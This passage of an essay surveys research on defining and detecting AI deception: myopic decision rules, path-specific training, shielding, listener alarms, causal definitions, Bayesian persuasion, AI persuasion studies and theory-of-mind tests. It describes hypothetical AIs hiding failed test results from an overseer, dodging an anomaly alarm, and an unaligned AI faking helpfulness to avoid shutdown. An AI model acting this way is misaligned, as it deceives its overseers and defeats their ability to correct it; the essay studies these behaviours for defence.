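However, the imitation is only as honest as whatever the system imitates, and Shimi was less confident than Hubinger that HCH would not be deceptive. An accurate simulation of a person also probably has to contain something that counts as an agent, and LCDT would then stop the system from steering its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern and had no solution for it. LCDT permits long-term plans as long as they don't work through anyone's decisions, so an agent could start building a factory if, under its prior, its later self will finish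 the job. When a commenter objected to calling this myopia, Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia".

### Training as if one path did not exist

LCDT is a decision rule, and nobody has shown how to get a trained network to follow it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build a similar cut into the training score. They focus on what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to harm on purpose and for which a good reward is hard to specify. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its recommender system should encourage, but the company could try to remove any reason for the system to change users' beliefs.

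An agent can have such a reason only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through the delicate thing, to its reward. Let Z be the delicate thing and *ā* some default action. A path-specific objective gives action *a* the score

U(*a*, Z as it would have been after *ā*).

The rest of the world responds to *a* as usual, but the training process calculates the reward as if Z had followed its natural course. Designers can estimate that course by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how Z tends to change, or holding Z at its current value. Over more than one step, experiments alone are not enough, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

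In a small demonstration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The researchers then treated the person's position as delicate and calculated rewards as if the person always stayed put. The agent took the long path, since pushing no longer brought any benefit. When they made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident, and then it took the short path. It responds to where the person is without moving them to get what it wants. (A real designer would presumably also want it to help the person out.)

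A second experiment used a simulated recommender system that earns a point for each click. Users become more interested in whatever topics they see, so the system can earn more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. When Farquhar and colleagues treated those tastes as delicate, users' preferences drifted less across 100 runs than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more, because an accurate system keeps showing users the same topics.

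Removing a system's reason to influence something is therefore enough only if its unintended effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. An overseer's beliefs about an AI's work don't seem stable, because any report will change them. Suppose the AI in the test-report example no longer cares about the verdict and picks a report at random. It would still show the easy pass for half of the flawed programs that have one. The trusting overseer would wrongly approve 7.5 percent of all programs, down from 15 percent when the AI sought approval. If the AI tried to inform the overseer, the figure would be zero.

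### Path removal and shielding compared

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund also trained agents on the war game they used to give a behavioral definition of deception. Without any safeguard, the signaller learned to defend whether it was strong or weak, which deceives the opponent when the signaller is weak. For path removal, they deleted the arrow from the signaller's move to the opponent's decision. If the chance of an attack is the same whatever the signaller does, its only remaining incentive is a small bonus for defending when strong and retreating when weak. The signaller learned to do exactly that, which is the best honest policy.

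Path removal worked here partly because the bonus happened to favor honesty. If a weak signaller had earned the bonus for defending, it would have defended, misleading the opponent as a side effect.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2, with equal probability) and sends a report to a partner, who has to bet on the number. The signaller gains when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the partner bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2). An honest signaller always reports the true number, while a deceptive one reports the next number on those occasions. The partner should still follow the deceptive signaller's reports, because they are right nine times in ten and a guess is right one time in three.

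The signaller can gain here only through the partner's bet. Removing that path makes every report worth the same to the signaller, so it learns nothing and the partner gets no information about the number.

Shielding did better. A shield is a monitor that replaces unsafe behavior with safe behavior, and Sahbane and colleagues applied theirs to whole policies during training. They begin with a policy they know is honest. The training process then proposes a policy that scores higher, and a program checks whether the signaller would deceive its partner in any situation that could arise in the game, using the same definition of deception as in the war game. If the program finds even one such situation, it rejects the new policy. Otherwise the new policy replaces the old one, and the search continues.

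| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path removal | Best honest policy | Learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Shielding preserves cooperation because it forbids only deception, not other influence. But it needs a definition of deception, which Shimi and Hubinger hoped to do without, and it repeats that definition's mistakes. For example, it would wrongly block the hiking guide whose stranger mistakenly imagines a rockfall.

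Users of the shield also need a safe policy to start from. This is easy to write by hand for a three-number game, but it is more or less what developers of a large model are trying to obtain. Users must also specify in advance which statement the partner might be deceived about and know how the partner will respond to each report, so the shield itself relies on a good listener model. The check has to cover every situation. The betting game has six, but a task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample in larger problems, but sampling would probably miss a policy that deceives only in one very rare situation, which is the kind of trigger that relaxed adversarial training was meant to deal with. They also don't know whether the search will reliably find a good policy outside such small games.

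### Letting the listener retaliate

A different approach doesn't restrict the speaker, but gives the listener a way to remove the incentive to deceive. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) studied agents that differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can handle. An agent can model others only if they use fewer layers than it does, so it can't work out a more sophisticated deceiver's intentions. It can still notice that the deceiver's behavior doesn't match any agent it can model.

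The setting is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender is either greedy or random. Rejecting a greedy sender's low offers can push it to offer more, but rejecting a random sender's offers doesn't affect later ones, so the receiver should accept everything from a random sender. A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would hardly ever make, and then offering very little. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting.

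Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two alarms. One uses gzip, a file-compression program, to compare the pattern of offers with 200 simulated sequences for each type of sender the receiver can model. This works because an unusually repetitive sequence compresses too well to be random. The other checks whether the receiver's total earnings are within the expected range. Once the behavior fits none of the known types, the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, but the sophisticated sender can predict it and so has a reason to avoid setting off the alarms.

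In one set of simulations, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. The sender still pretended to be random, but to do so it had to vary its offers and make some better ones. Against a less greedy sender, most settings of the alarms raised the receiver's average above the 0.1 per round it got when fooled, and the best setting doubled it. When the sender was greedier, retaliation came so early that nearly every setting left the receiver with less than 0.1, and the outcome was fairer mainly in that both players earned little.

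False alarms were a serious problem. With a sender that really was random, even lenient settings reduced the receiver's average from 0.5 to about 0.4, and strict ones made it quit the game almost every time. The earnings alarm can also go off when the receiver does better than expected, so an unusually generous partner may provoke retaliation. An overseer who used the same method might punish an AI for being more helpful than any system the overseer had seen.

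In a second game, which was zero-sum, an opponent sophisticated enough to see through a player's bluff won 2 points a round. When the researchers gave the bluffer an alarm, the bluffer detected that something was wrong and switched to its safest move, which in this game was also the truthful one. Both players then scored zero.

Something similar could help the overseer in the test-report example, provided that flaws are eventually discovered. The trusting overseer expects about 18 percent of programs with an easy pass to be flawed. If the AI shows an easy pass only when it is hiding a failure, all of those programs will be flawed. If the overseer's estimate were right, three flawed programs in a row would occur only about once in 180 times, so the overseer could then stop accepting easy passes, even without understanding how the trick worked.

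An AI that foresaw this could show the easy pass for its sound programs as well. Then about 18 percent of the programs with an easy pass would be flawed, as the overseer expects, so no alarm would go off. The overseer would still approve all the same programs, including the flawed ones. To catch the AI, the overseer would have to find out that it had the thorough results all along.

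## What the listener would do with full information

The overseer in the test-report example would reject some of the programs they approve if they could see the thorough results. This suggests that we can look for deception without reading an AI's aims by considering what the listener would do if they knew more. In the full-information test, we consider whether the listener would act the same if they knew the relevant fact, such as whether the program is flawed. In the disclosure test, we consider whether the influence would still work if the speaker revealed its plan.

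An AI fails both tests if it shows the overseer a program's result on an easy check and hides its failure on a thorough one. The overseer would reject the program on seeing the flaw, and would also reject it if the AI explained that it was showing the easy result because the other one looked bad. The two tests give different results in less obvious cases.

### Incentives to influence, signal and deceive

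Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, turned the full-information test into a formal definition. They left out beliefs and intentions because it is contentious to attribute these to AI systems. (Sahbane and colleagues used a later definition that puts both back in.) Their definition applies to causal games at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. It has three steps:

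- A speaker has an incentive to *influence* a decision if the listener, responding as well as possible, would have decided differently had the speaker followed some strategy that was worse for the speaker.
- It has an incentive to *signal* a fact if it has an incentive to influence the decision, but would have none if the listener could see the fact directly.
- It has an incentive to *deceive* the listener about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it and the listener decides differently from how they would on seeing it.

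The main example is a shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with a human's wishes or not, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help. The human sees this choice and then either shuts the AI down or leaves it running. The AI gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. An aligned AI also gains 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, while an unaligned AI loses 1 for helping and gains 1 for not helping. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one running, and loses 1 otherwise.

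Suppose the human shuts down any AI that doesn't help. The AI's payoffs are then:

| AI's strategy | If aligned | If unaligned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on its type | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 |
| Always help | 1 + 10 = 11 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 10 |

The AI therefore always helps. Its help tells the human nothing, so the human still thinks the odds are even and can expect 0 from either choice. Sparing every AI that helps is as good a response as any. (It would stop being one if unaligned AIs were even slightly more common than aligned ones.)

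If the AI had acted on its type, the human would have shut it down half the time instead of never, so it has an incentive to influence the decision. A human who could see the type would shut down exactly the unaligned AIs, whatever the AI did, so it also has an incentive to signal its type. And because the human in fact never shuts it down, it has an incentive to deceive. (Ward and colleagues write at one point that a human who saw the type would shut down the *aligned* AI, but their payoffs imply the reverse.)

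They call a strategy truthful if a listener who responds as well as possible always acts as though they had seen the fact. Their central theorem is that, in a two-player game, a speaker with an incentive to signal a fact has an incentive to deceive the listener about it if and only if the speaker's strategy is not truthful. This can fail with three or more players, because a truthful strategy has to get the truth across however the others respond. A speaker might use a strategy that gets the truth across in the actual equilibrium but would have failed in another.

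They also proved that truthfulness is best for the listener if the speaker affects the listener's payoff only through the listener's decision. In the shutdown game, the human's average payoff is 1 with a truthful AI and 0 with one that always helps.

### Speakers who do not know the fact

The two-player theorem allows no middle ground between conveying the whole truth and deceiving, even for a speaker with incomplete evidence. Suppose a weather forecaster honestly announces a 70 percent chance of rain. The listener takes an umbrella, but on three in ten such days it stays dry. A listener who had known the weather in advance would have left the umbrella at home on those days, so the forecaster's strategy does not count as truthful. As long as the forecaster wants people to make good use of the forecast, the definition implies an incentive to deceive them.

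Ward and colleagues knew their definition covered speakers who don't know the fact, and gave a more troubling example. An AI in a nuclear command system can pass an intelligence report to a human commander or withhold it. The AI hasn't read the report, which reveals whether an attack is coming. The AI wants to prevent any launch, while the commander wants to launch only in response to an attack. Without the report, the commander would launch if an attack is more likely than not, so in that case the AI passes it on. If an attack is less likely than not, the commander would hold fire, so the AI withholds the report. When the chance of an attack is 30 percent, withholding the report cuts the chance of a launch from 30 percent to zero.

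Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive in the second case, because the commander would launch after reading a warning. But the AI and the commander both put the chance of an attack at 0.3, and the AI has not led the commander to believe anything it does not believe itself. Under the working definition, then, the AI has kept the commander ignorant without deceiving anyone.

A narrower definition could require only honesty, meaning that a speaker accurately conveys what it believes. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that this would exclude the nuclear case. They also warned that a system could meet a standard of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs. An AI does something similar when it avoids the thorough test so as not to learn of a flaw. The full-information test catches this because the overseer would reject the flawed programs if it saw the flaws.

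The same test also flags an AI that reported everything it knew but had no access to the thorough test. To tell these two AIs apart, an inspector would have to ask whether the AI could have found out with reasonable effort, and why it didn't. That brings back the question about motives that the definition was meant to avoid.

In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI is rewarded for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault. It answers in coordinates so precise that the human can't interpret them and has to guess. They count this as deception that arises as a side effect. Most people would probably say the AI had failed to inform the human, as experts do when they answer in jargon.

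### A tutor who withholds the answer

A pupil is trying to add 1/2 and 1/3. The tutor knows that the answer is 5/6 but only suggests cutting a drawing of a cake into six pieces, so the pupil starts drawing. If the pupil could see the answer, they would copy it down instead, whatever the tutor suggested. The tutor's suggestion changes what the pupil does only because the pupil can't see the answer. Under the definition, the tutor therefore has an incentive to deceive, although the pupil believes nothing false.

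The theorem that truth is best for the listener does not apply here, because it assumes that seeing the fact matters only because it helps the listener decide. The point of the lesson is for the pupil to work out the answer, and seeing it would spoil that. Learning the solution early would likewise spoil a detective novel for its readers.

One repair is to suppose that the listener learns what the speaker is doing instead of the original fact. The pupil already knows that the tutor is holding back the answer, so being told this would change nothing. An overseer who learned that the AI was holding back a thorough result would ask for it. This version classifies the tutor as cooperative and still classifies the AI as deceptive, but it is already close to the disclosure test because it depends on the listener learning about the speaker's conduct.

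The restriction to equilibrium is also awkward. The trusting overseer does not respond as well as they could to the AI's actual strategy, so strictly speaking the formal definition doesn't apply to them, even though people who take reports at face value are the easiest to deceive.

An overseer can still use the informal version as an experiment, which is its main advantage over tests that require reading a model's aims. Someone runs the thorough test on a random sample of approved and rejected programs and checks whether the verdict would change. With the approval-seeking AI, it would change for 15 percent of all programs, so a sample of 20 would have only about a 4 percent chance of including none of them (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039). The experiment would not show whether the AI had hidden anything or lacked the evidence.

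### Would the influence survive disclosure?

The disclosure test gives the right result for the tutor and the forecaster. The tutor can explain that drawing the cake will help the pupil understand sixths, and the suggestion will still work. The forecaster can publish the whole method.

Some philosophers define manipulation in nearly these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) quotes Alan Strudler's description of influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of the chain of events behind it. Strudler offered this only as a sufficient condition for manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum go further and define manipulation as hidden influence, which its targets are not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

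A surprise party fails the disclosure test, because telling the guest the real reason for the trip to the restaurant would ruin the surprise. Yet few people would want inspectors to treat her friends like swindlers, and the guest might well be annoyed with anyone who told her beforehand.

It helps to disclose the general practice instead of the particular plan. A guest who knows that her friends sometimes throw surprise parties can still be surprised, and can ask them to stop if she hates them. Similarly, patients in a blind drug trial agree not to know which pill they are getting. But if an AI disclosed that it shows passing results from easy tests only when the thorough test has failed, it would never get another program approved that way. This version distinguishes the surprise party from the AI's selective reporting, though it requires the speaker to have a stable practice that someone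 can describe.

Tact would only partly survive full information. Suppose the woman who called Lebanese food "not bad" told her friend that she picks her words to spare his feelings. He would then hear "not bad" as mild dislike, so the phrase would no longer leave him in doubt about her opinion, though he might still appreciate the effort. Disclosure leaves some other impressions intact. For example, an interviewer knows why a candidate has dressed up, but the clothes still make a good impression. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts much of this behavior as manipulation but denies that manipulation is typically bad, because people depend on it to get along.

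#### Manipulation in the open

The disclosure test also lets through influence that most people would call manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses examples to show that manipulation need not be hidden. In one, taken from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another, Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, but the advertisements make her doubt her decision. An AI could similarly wear down an overseer with repeated appeals, even if the overseer saw through every one.

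Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on how alert the target is rather than on what the manipulator does. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think of the car. If she sees through this, by this definition he has not manipulated her, although he did exactly what he would have done with a less alert customer. An inspector who relied on either of the listener's tests would have a similar problem, since the verdict on an AI could depend on how attentive its overseer was. Klenk considers a definition that requires only an *attempt* to hide the influence, but notes that Susser and his co-authors explicitly require success.

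Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A speaker manipulates someone if it wants them to do, think or feel something and disregards whether its method reveals any reasons they have for doing so. Janice's father wants her to stay at home and would use guilt whether or not she learned anything about New York from it. An approval-seeking AI fits this description even when it shows a passing report from thorough tests of a sound program, because it would have used an uninformative report if that had worked equally well. Klenk's condition is thus close to a test of whether a system would still promote a belief that it knew to be false. The condition concerns the speaker, and it is broad. Klenk accepts that parents who get small children to do things without giving reasons are manipulating them, and suspects that this is often permissible.

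Robert Noggle instead looks at what the influence does to the listener's reasoning. In 1996 he proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person should pay most attention to what matters most for the choice. By this account, an AI that draws an overseer's attention to the easy test and away from the thorough one is manipulating them, even before they form a false belief. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgment. This could cover Janice, if she thinks she ought to go. To apply the account, an inspector would need a standard for good reasoning, and philosophers disagree about which one is right.

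### Evidence designed to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can steer a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the speaker's whole plan. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

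The prosecutor's best investigation always gives a "guilty" result for a guilty defendant, and also gives one for 3 in 7 of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and all of them get a "guilty" result. So do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, the probability of guilt is

30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
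|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent. Each of the judge's beliefs is justified by the evidence, but the judge makes no more correct decisions than without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

The judge's only mistakes are convictions of innocent defendants, so every acquitted defendant is innocent. Someone who reviewed only the acquittals would find no mistakes and conclude that the investigations were excellent. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved more generally that whenever the listener takes the action the sender likes least, the listener is certain that it is the right one.

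The prosecutor passes the disclosure test because his plan is already public, but he fails the full-information test because the judge, with full information, would free 30 of the people convicted. He doesn't seem to be manipulating the judge on Noggle's account, since the judge reasons as well as anyone could. He probably is on Klenk's account, since he cares about the evidence only as a way to get convictions.

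An AI could do the same to the overseer in the test-report example. Suppose it announces that it will run only the easy test and report every result. The overseer calculates that a program that passes has a 0.18 chance of being flawed, and approves it. The AI gets 85 percent of its programs approved, including the same flawed ones it could have gotten past a trusting overseer by hiding the thorough results. If the AI could design its own test to win the most approvals, it would choose one that passed every sound program and just under 58 percent of the flawed ones. The overseer would then be barely willing to approve, and the approval rate would rise only slightly, to almost 87.5 percent.

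It would be odd to call this AI a deceiver, since it has told the overseer everything it knows and how it learned it. But its overseer approves as many flawed programs as one whose AI hides its results. The remedy is to take the choice of test away from the AI. An overseer who can credibly promise to reject any program without a thorough result will get thorough results. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge cannot make that promise and can only respond to the evidence presented.

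The example depends on the rule that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. Without that rule, the judge would also have to wonder what the prosecutor had left out, as the wary overseer does.

### Persuading people with facts

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how listeners respond to evidence and whether its effects last once they learn more. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with counterevidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a three-round conversation. The conversations reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months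 later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the model had not discussed also fell.

According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of a set of the model's claims as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false, so this is a fairly clean case of persuasion by evidence. The model was trying to change people's minds, and it needed a good model of each listener to find the facts that would matter to them, but it moved them toward what they would presumably have believed with full information.

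In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they applied their criteria for screening participants. The researchers said a reanalysis upheld their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data, released that September, include 2,044 believers with complete ratings, down from the 2,190 participants in the original report. The reduction in belief is still about 20 percent.

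Follow-up experiments varied the conversations to find out why they work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 among 1,297 people. The effect held up under most of the changes, and the researchers attribute it to the facts presented. Another experiment, with nearly 1,000 people, found that the conversations worked whether participants thought the messages came from a person or an AI (summarized in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). This is only a partial test of disclosure, because it shows that the effect does not depend on being wrong about who is speaking. A full test would also tell participants what the speaker had been instructed to achieve.

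Other researchers asked whether the same method could promote false beliefs. In the four studies of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and skeptics differ in many other ways. Conversations in favor of a theory raised belief in it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against a theory. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote conspiracy theories.

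Afterwards, the researchers told participants when the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. This reversed the increase in belief. The participants changed their minds when they got better information, which is what the full-information test is meant to detect. Because they learned of the deception and received the corrections together, the result does not show whether disclosure alone would have been enough. Outside the study, people who have a misleading conversation usually don't get a correction afterwards.

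A much larger project casts doubt on one possible reading of these results, that a model which argues with plenty of facts is probably informing its listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with AI models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27 percent more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect.

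The most effective methods worked largely by getting models to make more factual claims, and the same methods tended to make those claims less accurate. We would expect this when training rewards changes in belief without checking whether the new beliefs are true. To a listener, such a conversation looks much like the ones Costello and colleagues used to debunk conspiracy theories. A listener who was told that the model was trying to persuade them might be more cautious, but still would not know which of its claims were false.

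## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

Persuasion experiments measure how much a model changes its listeners' views, but not whether it predicted how they would react. Researchers study those predictions with theory-of-mind tests, which cover three abilities. In the test-report example, the AI may be able to answer questions about beliefs, such as whether an overseer who has seen only the easy pass thinks the program is sound. It may be able to predict behavior from those beliefs, such as whether the overseer will approve. And it may be able to choose a report that gives the overseer a particular belief.

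Most theory-of-mind benchmarks consist of questions about other people's beliefs, according to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025). A model's answers can't show whether it would inform those people or mislead them, because what a speaker wants affects only the choice of what to say, not the understanding of what others believe.

### False-belief stories

Researchers first disputed whether language models understand beliefs at all (reviewed in Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new false-belief stories, which they could not have memorized. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the standard stories. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate"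 and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed the bag held chocolate.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony, though its training data probably included many of the test items. On a set of tasks that other researchers wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. Researchers later traced many of the errors on Ullman's stories to a poor grasp of the physical situation. Many of these errors disappeared when they stated that a person can see through a transparent bag.

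In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tried to assess safety using tests of this kind. They gave stories of increasing difficulty to open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. In some of the hardest stories, a character hides an inconvenient truth and the model has to take the deceived character's point of view. Newer models were better at reading comprehension, but their theory of mind had not improved correspondingly. Further training to follow instructions and safety policies tended to make models worse at the harder stories. They concluded that none of these models could scheme, which would involve secretly working against their developers or users.

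The weak scores apply only to the models tested, which are now at least a year old. Even for those models, the conclusion about scheming is too strong. In the grid game described earlier, Alice learned to hide her goal without modeling anyone, so a system can work against an observer whose beliefs it can't describe.

### Predicting an opponent

Unlike a story, a game requires the model to act on its predictions, and researchers can measure its performance in points. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 separate runs of language models with 251 people in two games.

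One of them, the inspection game, involves an overseer. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns points by anticipating the employer. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tried to anticipate their choices. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's move before each round, and the prediction determined their choice.

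| Model | Average payoff per round, ordinary prompt | Average payoff per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. All the others did worse. Predicting first helped every model that tried it, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned far more than they did without predicting. They may have become less repetitive, since groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more (a correlation of about 0.74 across eight groups). A model can therefore score higher in a game about anticipating someone without anticipating them any better.

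The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters in place of the usual moves and opponents that reasoned at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5, released in August 2025, adapted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed people. We expect today's best models to do at least as well.

In the inspection game, a player does well by shirking when it expects no inspection. The researchers set the payoffs and asked the models to play, so a high score shows only that a model can exploit gaps in inspection, not that it would do so in its work. The same behavior outside a game would be a serious warning sign.

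### Choosing which truths to tell

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested whether models can choose information to change someone's mind. In their game, a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A from a set of three. Each proposal has three effects. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four of them.

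The researchers built each game so that the target initially prefers one proposal, say C. The target switches to A if it learns two particular facts, but chooses B if it learns everything. The persuader wins if the target chooses A. It can't state anything false, so it has to reveal the two helpful facts and withhold those that favor B. An adviser who shared all the facts would lose every game, because the target would choose B.

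Every win against such a target therefore fails the full-information test, because the target would have chosen differently if it had known everything. The persuader is much like the approval-seeking AI that shows its overseer only the easy pass.

The target was a program that chose the option that best fit its assigned values. It accepted what it was told, answered questions truthfully, and gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the target's information and values in the "revealed" version of the game, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

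Random disclosure rarely works. Suppose a persuader reveals *n* facts, each picked at random from the nine, with repeats allowed. Two facts are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. The chance of avoiding both fatal facts is (7/9)^*n*, so the chance of winning is

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The part in square brackets is the chance of revealing both necessary facts, given that neither fatal one came up. The product peaks at about 7.5 percent when *n* = 6.

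The 124 human participants won 29 percent of hidden games and 22 percent of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of revealed games, but in hidden ones it did not do significantly better than a 10 percent baseline. It tended to start by disclosing facts and often failed to ask what the target knew or wanted. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences didn't help much. When the researchers instead made it choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80 percent of hidden games, though it played only 20. It could use the answers once it had them, so most of its difficulty was in asking for them.

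#### Persuading people without asking what they think

The same group tested a newer model, o3, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They first repeated the game with the program as the target, then replaced the program with people who had been told what to value, and finally with people who followed their own preferences.

| Target | Persuader | Success, revealed | Success, hidden |
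|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |

In the hidden games, o3 did worse than random against the program but won about half the time against people with assigned values, even though it asked them an average of only 0.4 questions per game. The researchers calculated that o3 would have won just 2 percent of those games if the program had responded to the same conversations.

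People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They often volunteered what they wanted to know. If two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader. The model also tried to change what people valued, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

Losing to o3 did not always hurt the targets. People with assigned values never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose better. Some games had an option that suited both sides better than the target's first choice. The full-information test would still flag a target who chose that option if a third proposal suited the target even better.

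These results matter for using theory of mind as a warning sign for deception, because a model that failed the strictest version of the test was still at least as persuasive as people. Moore and colleagues think o3 relies on learned associations between what one says and how people react, while people can also reason about beliefs as causes of behavior. They acknowledge that o3 might instead have struggled with planning several steps ahead, or with a target so unlike a normal conversation partner. The human results rest on few games, because the researchers dropped those in which the target's first choice did not match the target's values. The 94 percent, for instance, is 17 wins out of 18.

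### Recognizing a white lie

A model has to recognize white lies to avoid telling them, or to help an overseer judge another system's honesty. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 100 conversations. In one, Pearl invites her friends to a new restaurant. Jamey doesn't want to make her feel bad about her choice, so he says he has to work that weekend. While Pearl was away, he had told another friend that he finds upscale places stiff and expensive.

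The questions cover who knows what, whether the statement was true, why the speaker made it, and who could tell it was a lie. Twelve people answered questions on 15 of the conversations and got more than 85 percent right on every type of question. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did much worse. Even the best model identified both the falsehood and the kind motive less than half the time.

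The clearest weakness was in applying knowledge about beliefs. GPT-4o scored around 70 percent on questions about what one character thinks another believes, but below 10 percent when it had to list everyone who could recognize the lie. The format explains part of this gap, because the belief questions were multiple choice, while a list counted as wrong if even one name was missing. But people scored about 90 percent on the same kind of list.

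Many of the models' correct answers also depended on hints. DeepSeek-V3 spotted 79 percent of the lies when someone in the conversation stated a fact that contradicted them, but only 35 percent when nobody stated the truth. When it reasoned step by step, it picked the right motive from a list 75 percent of the time, but when it had to explain the motive in its own words, it was right 26 to 36 percent of the time, depending on how Liu and colleagues graded the answers. They did not test people on the version without a list, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to the grading.

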